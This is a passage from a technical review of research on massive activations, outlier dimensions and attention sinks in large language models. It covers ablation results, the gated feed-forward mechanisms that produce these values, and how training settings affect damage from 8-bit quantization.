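Dettmers and colleagues had run a similar experiment on outlier dimensions in 2022. They set these dimensions to zero at every token before the attention blocks used them. To measure the effect on attention, they treated each layer separately and passed the original attention weights forward, so that errors could not build up across layers. The largest attention weight fell from an average of about 40% to about 20%. To measure the effect on prediction, they let the changes carry through the whole network, and perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%.

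The experiment removed at most seven outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total. Removing seven random dimensions instead lowered the largest attention weight by no more than 0.3% and raised perplexity by 0.1%.

An increase of 600 to 1,000% makes perplexity 7 to 11 times as high. In LLaMA2-13B, setting two cells to zero made perplexity more than 1,000 times as high. The experiments used different models and changed the values at different points in the network, so they don't show that massive activations matter more than outlier dimensions in general.

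The 2022 experiment may also have removed massive activations, because setting a column to zero removes any massive activation in it. The two kinds of outlier occupied separate dimensions in the two LLaMA2 models, but nobody had checked whether they did in the models in the 2022 survey. If some of the removed columns contained massive activations at the first token, removing them could have weakened an attention sink and caused part of the fall from 40% to 20%.

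Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero. Because the large values in each dimension nearly always share a sign, this removes a large constant as well as whatever varies from token to token. They did not try replacing the dimensions with their averages, so their result can't show whether the dimensions hold constants or information about each token.

### What setting a value to zero can show

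If setting a massive activation to zero makes performance collapse, the rest of the trained network depends on that activation being nonzero, so it isn't a leftover with no effect. But the collapse doesn't measure how useful the activation is, because setting it to zero may itself cause damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to a model, not a neutral one.

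Setting a massive activation to zero gives it an extreme value. Zero is 18 standard deviations from the mean of the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, and 87 standard deviations from the mean of the largest in LLaMA2-13B. The later layers never received such an input during training.

Removing the massive activations also changes the rest of the row, because RMSNorm no longer shrinks the ordinary values. If those values are all 0.2 and the two massive activations at the first token of LLaMA2-7B are at their averages, removing these two of the row's 4,096 values makes the ordinary values that reach the next block about 230 times larger.

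The control experiments don't remove this problem because they match the number of activations changed but not the size of the change. Mingjie Sun and colleagues also set an equal number of median-sized activations to zero and saw no loss of performance. But setting an activation of 0.2 to zero barely changes the row, whereas setting one of 2,557 to zero removes almost all of the row's magnitude. The random dimensions used as a control in the 2022 experiment have the same limitation.

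*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* includes a better control. It covers models that use ordinary attention in only some layers. The other layers use a more efficient form that compresses earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. Before every ordinary attention layer, the researchers set the four largest values at the first token either to zero or to the average of the same dimension over all tokens in the prompt. Both versions remove the massive activation, because this average is an ordinary-sized value, unlike the one that Mingjie Sun and colleagues used. The table gives average accuracy on four tasks that require finding information in a text.

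| Model | Unchanged | Four largest set to zero | Four largest set to an ordinary value | Four random values set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340M parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| 1.3B parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 21.9% | 47.1% |

Removing the massive activations lowers accuracy with every replacement value tested, so the damage doesn't come only from using zero. In the smaller model, an ordinary value causes less than a third of the accuracy loss that zero causes, and in the larger model it causes more. When the researchers set the massive activations to zero but kept the RMSNorm scaling factor at its original value, accuracy still dropped substantially. The enlargement of the other values in the row therefore can't fully explain the damage either, at least in these models.

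Other results from the same study are hard to explain if each massive activation contributes a fixed amount. In one model with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on ten tasks was 63.6%. It fell to 60.6% when the researchers zeroed one value per attention layer, to 44.7% with two, and to 49.6% with four. In another model, zeroing two values raised accuracy on the question-answering task SQuAD from 42.9% to 54.1%. Some of the damage probably comes from unfamiliar combinations of values, and removing fewer values can do more harm than removing more.

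A standard way to avoid giving a model unfamiliar values is to replace an activation with its value from another text. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favors this method partly because it preserves outliers. But a massive activation is nearly the same in every text, so this method would put back almost the same number, much like setting the activation to its average, and no natural replacement would remove the large value.

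*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in small image classifiers, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. This is probably because zero was a common value for those units, which it is not for a massive activation.

Another approach is to prevent the model from producing the massive activation. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) does this in LLaMA3-8B by leaving out the first layer's feed-forward output at the BOS token, and the attention sinks then fail to form. This is good evidence that the sinks depend on that output, but the experiment removes all of it, including the ordinary values, and the later layers still receive a hidden state for that token unlike any in training.

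### Models that lose little when the values are removed

Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran their interventions on only two language models, both from the LLaMA2 family. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in 17 of their 18 models and set them to zero in each. The table gives perplexity on WikiText with the BOS token included. A gated feed-forward block multiplies two transformed copies of its input together.

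| Model | Gated feed-forward blocks | Unchanged | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | yes | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | yes | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | yes | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | yes | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA2-7B | yes | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | yes | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | yes | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | no | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | yes | 8.05 | 102 |
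| Gemma-2-9B | yes | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | no | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | yes | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 | yes | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | yes | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| GPT-2 | no | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| OPT-6.7B | no | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | no | 64.40 | 64.30 |

Removal is not always harmful. In eight of the 17 models, perplexity rises by no more than about 11%, and in GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B it hardly changes. The result for Phi-2 is less reliable because its perplexity is 64 even without intervention, much worse than that of the far smaller GPT-2. Owen and colleagues tested Phi-2 on sequences of 4,096 tokens, twice the length it was designed for, which probably explains the poor baseline.

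The results for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B suggest that setting massive activations to zero does more than remove useful information. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, so a model that gave each one equal probability would have a perplexity of about 33,000. The altered model's perplexity is 26 million, so it must be giving extremely low probability to many of the correct tokens, as one would expect from a network pushed into an unfamiliar state.

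Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models will fail. Four of the five models without gated blocks are barely affected, but so are four of the 12 with them. Size doesn't explain the difference either. Among the Gemma-3 models, the one with 4 billion parameters fails badly, while the smaller and larger ones lose little. Owen and colleagues saw a weak pattern in which the damage tends to be greater when massive activations rise quickly in the early layers, stay flat and fall quickly at the end.

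One possible reason is that a single intervention doesn't remove the values equally well in every model. In LLaMA2-7B, one layer adds nearly the whole value, so setting the value to zero after that layer removes it permanently. In OPT the values build up over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they rise in several steps, so later layers in those models may add large values again. Perplexity alone can't show whether this happens. Testing it would require measuring the same cells in later layers after the intervention, or setting them to zero at every layer.

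Removing massive activations may also have effects that perplexity doesn't measure. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested a small vision transformer, a GPT model and Pythia-160M on inputs altered to cause mistakes. The alterations changed more predictions when the massive activations were set to zero, while setting random activations to zero made only a slight difference.

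Massive activations don't appear in Gemma-2-9B when the BOS token is missing. Leaving out the token raises the model's perplexity from 6.38 to 122.6, but keeping it and setting the massive activations to zero raises perplexity only to 7.09. Most of the increase without the BOS token must therefore come from something other than the loss of the massive activations.

OLMo-2-7B, the only model in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations, has a perplexity of 5.76 on WikiText, better than the older OLMo-7B. Mingjie Sun and colleagues retrained GPT-2 with explicit attention biases, and it predicted text as well as the standard version without developing massive activations. Transformers can therefore work well without massive activations, even though a trained model such as LLaMA2-7B can depend heavily on them.

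## How the weights produce a massive activation and an attention sink

Setting massive activations to zero shows how much a model depends on them, but not where they come from. Shangwen Sun and colleagues looked for their source in the weights of seven Llama and Qwen models. They call a token that carries massive activations a *spike token*, and explain how it gets its large values and why other tokens then attend to it.

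### Early blocks add the values and late blocks cancel them

Comparing the residual stream with what each block adds to it shows that all seven models follow the pattern already described for LLaMA2-7B. One or two early blocks add the massive activations, and one or more late blocks add values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those dimensions, so the large values stay almost unchanged.

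The table gives the layers where this happens. Feed-forward blocks are responsible unless otherwise noted in the table. The last column gives the share of vocabulary entries that become spike tokens when they come first in a text. The early layer listed for Llama 3 8B comes from *House of Cards*.

| Model | Layers | Values added in layer | Values cancelled in layer | Vocabulary that spikes in first position |
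|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 | 99.65% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 (attention) | 99.65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 2 | 32 | 99.77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 (attention) | 98.40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45, 46, 47, 48 (attention) | 98.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 (attention) | 99.93% |

Feed-forward blocks produce the massive activations in all seven models. Attention blocks take part in cancelling them in four models, and in Qwen3-14B an attention block cancels them alone.

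The cancellation matters because the model normalizes the residual stream once more before it predicts the next token. If the massive activations were still there, this normalization would shrink the other entries in the row to nearly zero, and the model would make almost the same prediction after every spike token.

A single block probably can't cancel the values exactly. RMSNorm rescales the row before the block uses it, so the block's input is nearly the same whether the largest value was 2,400 or 2,700. The block can subtract a typical value, but a difference of a hundred or so would remain. This may be why several models have more than one cancelling block.

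### How a feed-forward block amplifies one direction

The feed-forward blocks in these models are gated. For a normalized row $h$, the output is

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero: 5 becomes 4.97, and −5 becomes −0.03.

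The vector inside the outer brackets is longer than $h$, and its entries are called units. Unit $i$ has a row of gate weights $g_i$, a row of up weights $u_i$, and a weight $w_{ki}$ that connects it to output dimension $k$. Written out for one dimension, the output is

$$F(h)_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h).$$

Shangwen Sun and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through LLaMA2-7B and found that, in the blocks that add or cancel massive activations, SiLU hardly changes the gate values of spike tokens. They therefore replace $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$ with $x$, which gives

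$$F(h)_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h) = h^\top U_k h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top.$$

Each output dimension is now a quadratic function of the input, with its own matrix $U_k$. Only the symmetric part of that matrix, $S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^\top)$, affects the result. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors $s_j$, here of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, so

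$$h^\top S_k h = \sum_j \lambda_j (s_j \cdot h)^2.$$

In most dimensions no eigenvalue stands out. In the dimensions that hold massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others, and its term dominates the sum:

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_\star (s_\star \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_\star\, d \cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s_\star$. The last step follows because RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so its projection onto $s_\star$ is $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$. The published paper has $\lambda_\star\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ here. This seems to be a misprint, since the line before it includes the square.

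With 4,096 dimensions, $\cos^2\theta$ averages 1/4,096 for a row pointing in a random direction, so the output is about $\lambda_\star$. A row with a cosine of 0.5 gives $1{,}024\,\lambda_\star$, and a perfectly aligned row gives $4{,}096\,\lambda_\star$. Without the square, perfect alignment would give only $64\,\lambda_\star$.

The dimensions with massive activations also have nearly the same eigenvector $s_\star$, so a token that lines up with it gets large values in all of them. The weights fix the sign of each value and the ratios between them. This explains why LLaMA2-7B always has one large positive value and one large negative value at the first token. The two should also grow and shrink together, and Shangwen Sun and colleagues report that the ratios stay almost constant across prompts.

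The shared eigenvector comes from a few units whose gate weights $g_i$ and up weights $u_i$ are nearly parallel, and for which some of the output weights $w_{ki}$ are unusually large. If one such unit dominates, $U_k$ is roughly $w_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top$, whose main eigenvector lies along the direction that $g_i$ and $u_i$ share. This direction is the same for every output dimension $k$ because only the size and sign of $w_{ki}$ depend on $k$.

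One can check part of this without running any text, because $U_k$ depends only on the weights. In LLaMA2-7B, the dimensions with massive activations have by far the largest matrices $U_k$, and these large matrices occur only in the blocks that add or cancel the massive activations. In Llama 3 8B, the dimensions with the largest matrices are 788, 1384 and 4062, which are also the ones with massive activations.

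*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) had already given a related explanation based on linear approximations of the blocks. It found that a particular input direction triggers the large values and that negative eigenvalues in a late layer explain the sudden drop.

The quadratic formula applies only to gated blocks. GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B have no gated blocks but still develop massive activations, so there must be at least one other way to produce them.

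### Why the first token points in that direction

The amplifier has no effect unless a token lines up with $s_\star$. Whether a token does depends mostly on its position, not on which word it is. Shangwen Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary entry at the start of a text, and at least 98% became spike tokens in each of the seven models. The same entries rarely became spike tokens at later positions.

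Llama models don't add position information to the residual stream directly. They rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which changes only the attention scores. But the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 in every head whatever the scores are. Its attention output is therefore

$$F_{\text{attn}}(h) = \sum_m W_O^{(m)\top} W_V^{(m)\top} h = Mh,$$

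where $W_V^{(m)}$ and $W_O^{(m)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $m$. The matrix $M$ depends only on the weights, so the first token goes through the same linear map in every text. For a later token, the output usually also depends on the tokens before it. Training can therefore shape $M$ to turn first tokens toward $s_\star$ while leaving most other tokens alone.

More than 30,000 different embeddings end up pointing in much the same direction. A fixed linear map doesn't fully explain this, because linear maps generally send different vectors to different places. The embeddings probably share a component that $M$ and the other early weights amplify much more than the rest. This is consistent with the exceptions, which are mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings are still close to their initial values, so they may never have acquired that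 component.

In some models, such as Mistral-7B, the first position doesn't reliably trigger massive activations. *House of Cards* reports that a BOS token in Mistral-7B gets massive activations even when it comes later in the text, so the token's own embedding can be enough to trigger them. In LLaMA2, by contrast, the first position triggers them but a BOS token elsewhere does not.

### Periods, line breaks and other later tokens

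A period or line break in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, so it must reach $s_\star$ in another way. Shangwen Sun and colleagues propose that it attends mostly to itself in the early layers and so behaves much like a first token.

The reason lies in the learned gains that RMSNorm applies to each dimension. With gains $\gamma_i$, the squared length of a normalized row is

$$d\,\frac{\sum_i \gamma_i^2 h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2},$$

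which is $d$ times an average of the squared gains, weighted by the squared values in the row. A row therefore comes out longer if its large values fall in dimensions with large gains. The embeddings of periods and line breaks are nearly parallel to the vector of gains, so these tokens come out unusually long. According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, this causes many heads to put most of the token's attention on itself, whatever text comes before it. The attention block then applies nearly the same linear map as it does to a first token.

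This account is less complete than the one for first tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first period or line break becomes a spike token, but every period should become one if periods attended to themselves regardless of context. In Mistral-7B, the first period loses its massive activations when the text starts with a BOS token. In these cases, the period may attend to the earlier token instead of itself, which would fit the proposed mechanism but would mean that context matters. Wang et al. also found that first tokens and later tokens reach their large values through different computations.

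Some evidence suggests that both kinds of token trigger the same units. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3.2-3B fine-tuned to transcribe speech from sound and video. Fine-tuning created new spike tokens in the middle of the input, often at markers such as the start or end of the audio. In layer 2, the same group of units had large positive gate values for all spike tokens and negative ones for other tokens. SiLU lets the positive values through and blocks the negative ones, so only spike tokens got massive activations.

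They also changed the direction of individual tokens while keeping their length. When they gave a spike token the direction of a nearby ordinary token, its massive activations and attention sink disappeared. When they gave an ordinary token the direction of the BOS token, both appeared. This would be strong evidence if the change came before layer 2's feed-forward block, but their formula doesn't specify the layer. After that block, the BOS token's direction already includes its massive activations, so the change would copy them to the ordinary token.

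### From the massive activation to the attention sink

Once a token has massive activations, RMSNorm makes it look almost the same as every other spike token. Suppose that a row has 4,096 dimensions, with one value of 2,500, one of −1,500, and the remaining 4,094 at either 0.5 or −0.5. Its length is

$$\sqrt{2{,}500^2 + 1{,}500^2 + 4{,}094 \times 0.5^2} \approx 2{,}916.$$

RMSNorm rescales the row to length 64, so it multiplies every value by $64/2{,}916 \approx 0.022$. The two large values become about 55 and −33, and the others become about 0.01 in magnitude.

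A second spike token might have the same two large values but the opposite sign in all 4,094 other dimensions. The two rows could have pointed in opposite directions before the massive activations appeared, but the cosine of the angle between them is now 0.9998. If the second token's large values are both 10% smaller, they still come out as about 55 and −33, because only their ratio matters. Shangwen Sun and colleagues measured this effect in LLaMA2-7B, where spike tokens differ from one another before the early feed-forward block and have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

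An attention head computes a token's key by multiplying this row by its key matrix $W_K$. If the large values are in dimensions $a$ and $b$, the key is approximately

$$k \approx 55\,r_a - 33\,r_b,$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rows of $W_K$ for those dimensions. The other 4,094 dimensions contribute little. If the rows of $W_K$ are about equally large and the small terms have mixed signs, together they make up only about 1% of the key's length. Every spike token therefore has nearly the same key in a given head, apart from the rotation for its position. In practice, Shangwen Sun and colleagues find that these keys vary in only one or two dimensions, even though each head has far more available.

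A constant key doesn't create an attention sink by itself. The head's queries must also match it better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens. Because the spike token's key hardly changes between texts, training can adjust the query weights to match it in every text. Suppose that a token can attend to 100 tokens, including the spike token, and that the spike token's score is higher than each of the others by $\delta$. The softmax then gives it a weight of

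$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + 99}.$$

This is 1% when $\delta = 0$, 60% when $\delta = 5$, and 97% when $\delta = 8$. In a head without a sink, queries match the spike token's key no better than they match ordinary keys, so attention depends on the content of the text.

The evidence for this last step is the least direct. Shangwen Sun and colleagues show it with a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the queries and keys from one head with a sink and one without. This method keeps nearby points together but can distort larger distances. The map illustrates the explanation but doesn't show how large the score differences are across the model's heads.

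The timing also shows that massive activations can't be the whole cause of attention sinks. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B develops massive activations in the feed-forward block of layer 7, and that its attention sinks become prominent in layer 8. But they also observed a sink in layer 7, where attention runs before the feed-forward block, so something in the first token's row must have drawn attention before its massive activations appeared. Sinks also form without massive activations in some models retrained with different normalization.

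### Super weights, massive weights and a single layer

Other researchers have traced the effect to individual weights, rows of weights, or a whole layer. Most of these explanations describe different parts of the same calculation.

The narrowest finding, from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, is that setting just one weight to zero can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. They call such a weight a *super weight*, and a blog post from Apple calls the corresponding large values "super activations". In the formula above, a super weight is an unusually large $w_{ki}$, which connects a strongly active unit to a dimension with a massive activation.

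Not every large weight has this effect. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that super weights are critical in two OLMo models, but setting the largest weights to zero had no effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B have a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

This makes sense if $w_{ki}$ matters only when unit $i$ is strongly active, since a large weight on an inactive unit contributes almost nothing. The Gemma result has another possible explanation, because Gemma-2-9B predicts text nearly as well after its massive activations are set to zero. The two results show only that size alone doesn't find critical weights, which both models may still have.

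*House of Cards* examines the preceding step, in which weights make a unit strongly active. It identifies the units with the largest values at the BOS token and calls their rows in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ *massive weights*. In Llama-3-8B, the rows for the top five units contain about 41,000 weights, or 0.0005% of the model. The researchers set these rows to zero in one test and all the other rows in the same two matrices to zero in another. The table gives average perplexity on three text datasets and average accuracy on five benchmarks.

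| Model | Unchanged | Top five rows set to zero | Only top five rows kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, perplexity | 8.22 | 122.74 | 20.95 |
| Llama-3-8B, accuracy | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, perplexity | 5.43 | 7,707 | 6.89 |
| Llama-3-70B, accuracy | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, perplexity | 3.61 | 1,135 | 5.81 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, accuracy | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

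Both tests in *House of Cards* changed only one layer and left the rest of the model intact. They show that producing massive activations is the most important thing this layer's feed-forward block does. They provide little evidence about where most of the learning took place, so they don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that pretraining concentrates on the massive weights. In Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single row in each matrix nearly restores the original accuracy, as expected if one unit can produce most of the effect. Models with 70 billion parameters or more need about 30 rows.

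In Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts per layer, the effect is also concentrated. The layer that creates massive activations assigns the BOS token almost entirely to one expert.

Shi and colleagues attribute massive activations to the combined effect of RMSNorm and the feed-forward block in one layer, which they call the *Massive Emergence Layer*, or ME layer. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's large values fall in dimensions with large RMSNorm gains, so its normalized vector is much longer than those of other tokens. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further. When they removed this RMSNorm step, the massive activations still appeared but were much smaller.

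With layer 7's feed-forward block removed, massive activations still appeared in the middle layers but faded in the deeper ones. So the block is their main source in the intact model, but other parts of the network can also produce large values. Shangwen Sun and colleagues likewise find two layers that add these values in Qwen2.5-7B, while Shi and colleagues list only one.

The two studies agree on layer 7 for Qwen3-8B, but the layer is less clear in some other models. Shi and colleagues place the ME layer at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version. A later study found that massive activations appear in layer 2 of a DeepSeek model built from Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning rarely moves massive activations, so the studies probably use different criteria for where the activations begin. Shi and colleagues also report, without explaining it, that the first token gets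 massive activations again in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B. These could be the large opposite values that cancel the original ones.

### One input dimension as the trigger

The later study, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), narrows the trigger to one dimension of the feed-forward block's input, which it calls the *massive activation gating channel*. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is dimension 894. For one random text, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. All other dimensions at the first token were below 2 in magnitude.

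To test whether this value is enough, they gave the block random inputs and moved the largest number in each to dimension 894. This produced massive activations in the output, but moving the same number to dimension 0 or 1742 didn't.

They also explain the effect mathematically. Let $x$ be the value in the gating dimension, and keep the rest of the input fixed. As $x$ grows, SiLU lets through the units whose gate weight for that dimension is positive and shuts off those whose gate weight is negative. For a unit that stays on, the gate and up values both grow in proportion to $x$, so their product grows with $x^2$. The output approaches

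$$F(h) \approx x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j,$$

where $\omega_j$ is the column of $W_{\text{down}}$ for unit $j$, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha_j$ combines that column's original length with the unit's gate and up weights. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, unit 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared $\alpha_j$. Its column is close to zero except in a few dimensions, and those are the dimensions with massive activations.

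Mao and colleagues dispute Shangwen Sun and colleagues' assumption that SiLU leaves the gate values of spike tokens almost unchanged. In six models, they compared the whole vector of gate values before and after SiLU. If SiLU had no effect, the cosine similarity between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. The table also gives the gating dimension and whether its value must be large and positive or large and negative.

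| Model | Layer | Gating dimension | Sign | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | 310 | positive | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 717 | positive | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | positive | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | negative | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | negative | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | negative | 0.23 | 0.16 |

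The assumption holds roughly in LLaMA2-7B, the model for which Shangwen Sun and colleagues demonstrated it, but clearly fails in the two Qwen models. In the Qwen models, most of the gate vector's length comes from negative values that SiLU reduces to almost zero. A matrix $U_k$ that adds up all the units as if they were active can therefore be badly wrong for these models, as can its eigenvector.

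The rest of the explanation doesn't depend on this assumption. A massive activation comes from a few units, and if their gate values are large and positive, SiLU hardly changes them, even if it changes thousands of others. Mao and colleagues also find that the output grows with the square of the input. They agree that an early feed-forward block adds the values and that the residual stream carries them forward. Their results don't contradict the account of the first token's attention or of how RMSNorm produces nearly constant keys.

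The two studies also identify some of the same weights as *House of Cards*. Mao and colleagues find that units 7890 and 10411 dominate in LLaMA2-7B, and *House of Cards* lists both among its massive weights. Three units share the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is another reason removing a single weight might do little harm there.

The researchers acknowledge that explaining the effect in some models may require several gating dimensions rather than one. In QwQ-32B, several of the dimensions that best distinguished the first token already held massive activations from earlier in the network, so the researchers skipped these and chose the next suitable dimension.

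Mao and colleagues also changed dimension 894 at the first token of ten sentences in LLaMA-3.2-1B and measured attention in the next layer. The first token normally received 89% of the attention on average. That share stayed almost the same for every value down to −2.5, including zero, and fell to about 46% at −7.5 and below. A strongly negative value can weaken the sink, but the sink doesn't require the usual value of 8.8. Either the other dimensions can trigger massive activations without a large value in dimension 894, or the sink in that layer can persist without massive activations. Their results don't establish which is true, because they show the block's output only with dimension 894 set to 25, where massive activations are present, and to −25, where they are absent.

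## Retraining models to test whether size causes the outliers

Surveys of released models can't show whether size causes the outliers, because developers rarely change size alone. For example, OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B are almost the same size, but simple 8-bit quantization damages OPT-175B much more. Size can't explain this difference, but architecture, training data, hardware or optimization settings could, because the two models differ in all of them.

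In a controlled experiment, researchers train the same architecture several times from random starting weights, changing one setting each time. If outliers appear in some runs but not others while the size stays the same, size can't be their only cause. Few groups have the resources to do this with large models. In the main study of this kind, training one model with 52 billion parameters took about 20 days on 2,048 processor cores.

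### Training a 6-billion-parameter model with different settings

That study is *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, in which Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues at the company Cohere trained 17 models with between 410 million and 52 billion parameters. They varied four settings:

- *Weight decay* shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, which discourages large ones. They tried strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.
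- *Gradient clipping* limits how far one batch of text can move the weights. They either capped the length of the gradient at 1 or left it uncapped.
- *Dropout* sets a random share of each block's output to zero before adding it to the residual stream. They tried shares of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8.
- The *number format* was one of two 16-bit formats, fp16 or bf16. The exponent has 5 bits in fp16 and 8 in bf16, so very small numbers are more likely to become zero in fp16.

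They started with 410-million-parameter models, but quantization barely harmed these, so they moved to 6 billion parameters. They trained each variant for up to 75,000 steps, or about 39 billion tokens. Then they converted the weights and activations to 8 bits, with one scale for each token's activations and one for each column of weights. The table shows the average relative change in score on eight tasks.

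| Number format | Weight decay | Gradient clipping | Dropout | Change after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.1 | yes | 0 | +0.32% |
| bf16 | 0.01 | yes | 0 | +0.77% |
| bf16 | 0.001 | yes | 0 | +0.41% |
| bf16 | 0.1 | no | 0 | −0.09% |
| bf16 | 0.01 | no | 0 | −0.26% |
| bf16 | 0.001 | no | 0 | −1.36% |
| bf16 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | +0.31% |
| bf16 | 0.1 | yes | 0.4 | −0.27% |
| bf16 | 0.1 | yes | 0.8 | −0.57% |
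| fp16 | 0.1 | yes | 0 | −0.76% |
| fp16 | 0.01 | yes | 0 | −1.73% |

Weaker weight decay makes quantization more harmful when gradients aren't clipped. With clipping, quantization doesn't hurt the bf16 models at any of the three weight decay strengths. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that clipping partly makes up for weak weight decay, and the table suggests that in bf16 either clipping or strong weight decay is enough to prevent the harm.

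More dropout also increases the loss, although the model with a dropout of 0.8 was already poor before quantization. Its average score was 51, compared with about 66 for the model without dropout.

The number format had the largest effect. Both fp16 models lost accuracy, and they trained successfully only when the LayerNorm calculations ran in 32 bits. This might help explain why the two released models differ, because BLOOM-176B's training used bf16 and OPT-175B's used fp16. The type of positional embedding, which also differs between them, hardly mattered. Three models with different types were within 0.06% of one another after quantization.

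Most of these effects are small, and some may be noise. One of the eight tasks has only 100 questions, so a single changed answer moves the average by about 0.18%. In the fp16 model with a weight decay of 0.1, three changed answers on this task account for 0.56 of the 0.76% loss. The losses of 1.36% and 1.73% are more convincing. Those two models lost 3.0 and 4.3 points of accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. LAMBADA accuracy rose in all three bf16 models with clipping and no dropout.

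A loss of accuracy after quantization doesn't prove that a model has outlier dimensions. None of these models had any under the 2022 criterion, but at the lower magnitude cut-off of 4.2, the fp16 model with a weight decay of 0.01 had six, affecting 65.5% of layers and 68.4% of token positions. That model also lost the most accuracy. The other 6-billion-parameter variants still had no outlier dimensions, so the results are good evidence that training settings can determine whether they form at a given size.

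But the bf16 model that lost 1.36% had no outlier dimensions at either cut-off. Its loss must have another cause, or its large values must be spread in a way the criterion doesn't capture. Ahmadian and colleagues accept that the number of outlier dimensions doesn't consistently predict quantization damage.

Among the models trained with a weight decay of 0.01, the rounding error in the input to attention in a middle layer was 6.9 times as large in the fp16 model as in the bf16 model. The fp16 model's learned LayerNorm gains varied twice as much, and its attention weights could lengthen a vector by up to four times as much. Uneven gains can enlarge outliers, but they aren't always responsible. In the OPT model of similar size, every gain is 1, yet the rounding error is 27.7 times that of the final 6-billion-parameter Cohere model.

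### One recipe from 410 million to 52 billion parameters

The researchers then combined the settings that seemed best for quantization: bf16, a weight decay of 0.1, gradient clipping and no dropout. They trained models of four sizes with these settings for more than 200,000 steps each. The table shows the models' average scores on the eight tasks.

| Parameters | Before quantization | After 8-bit quantization | Difference |
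|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 59.36 | 58.85 | −0.51 |
| 6B | 72.67 | 72.18 | −0.49 |
| 13B | 72.83 | 72.59 | −0.24 |
| 52B | 77.31 | 77.39 | +0.08 |

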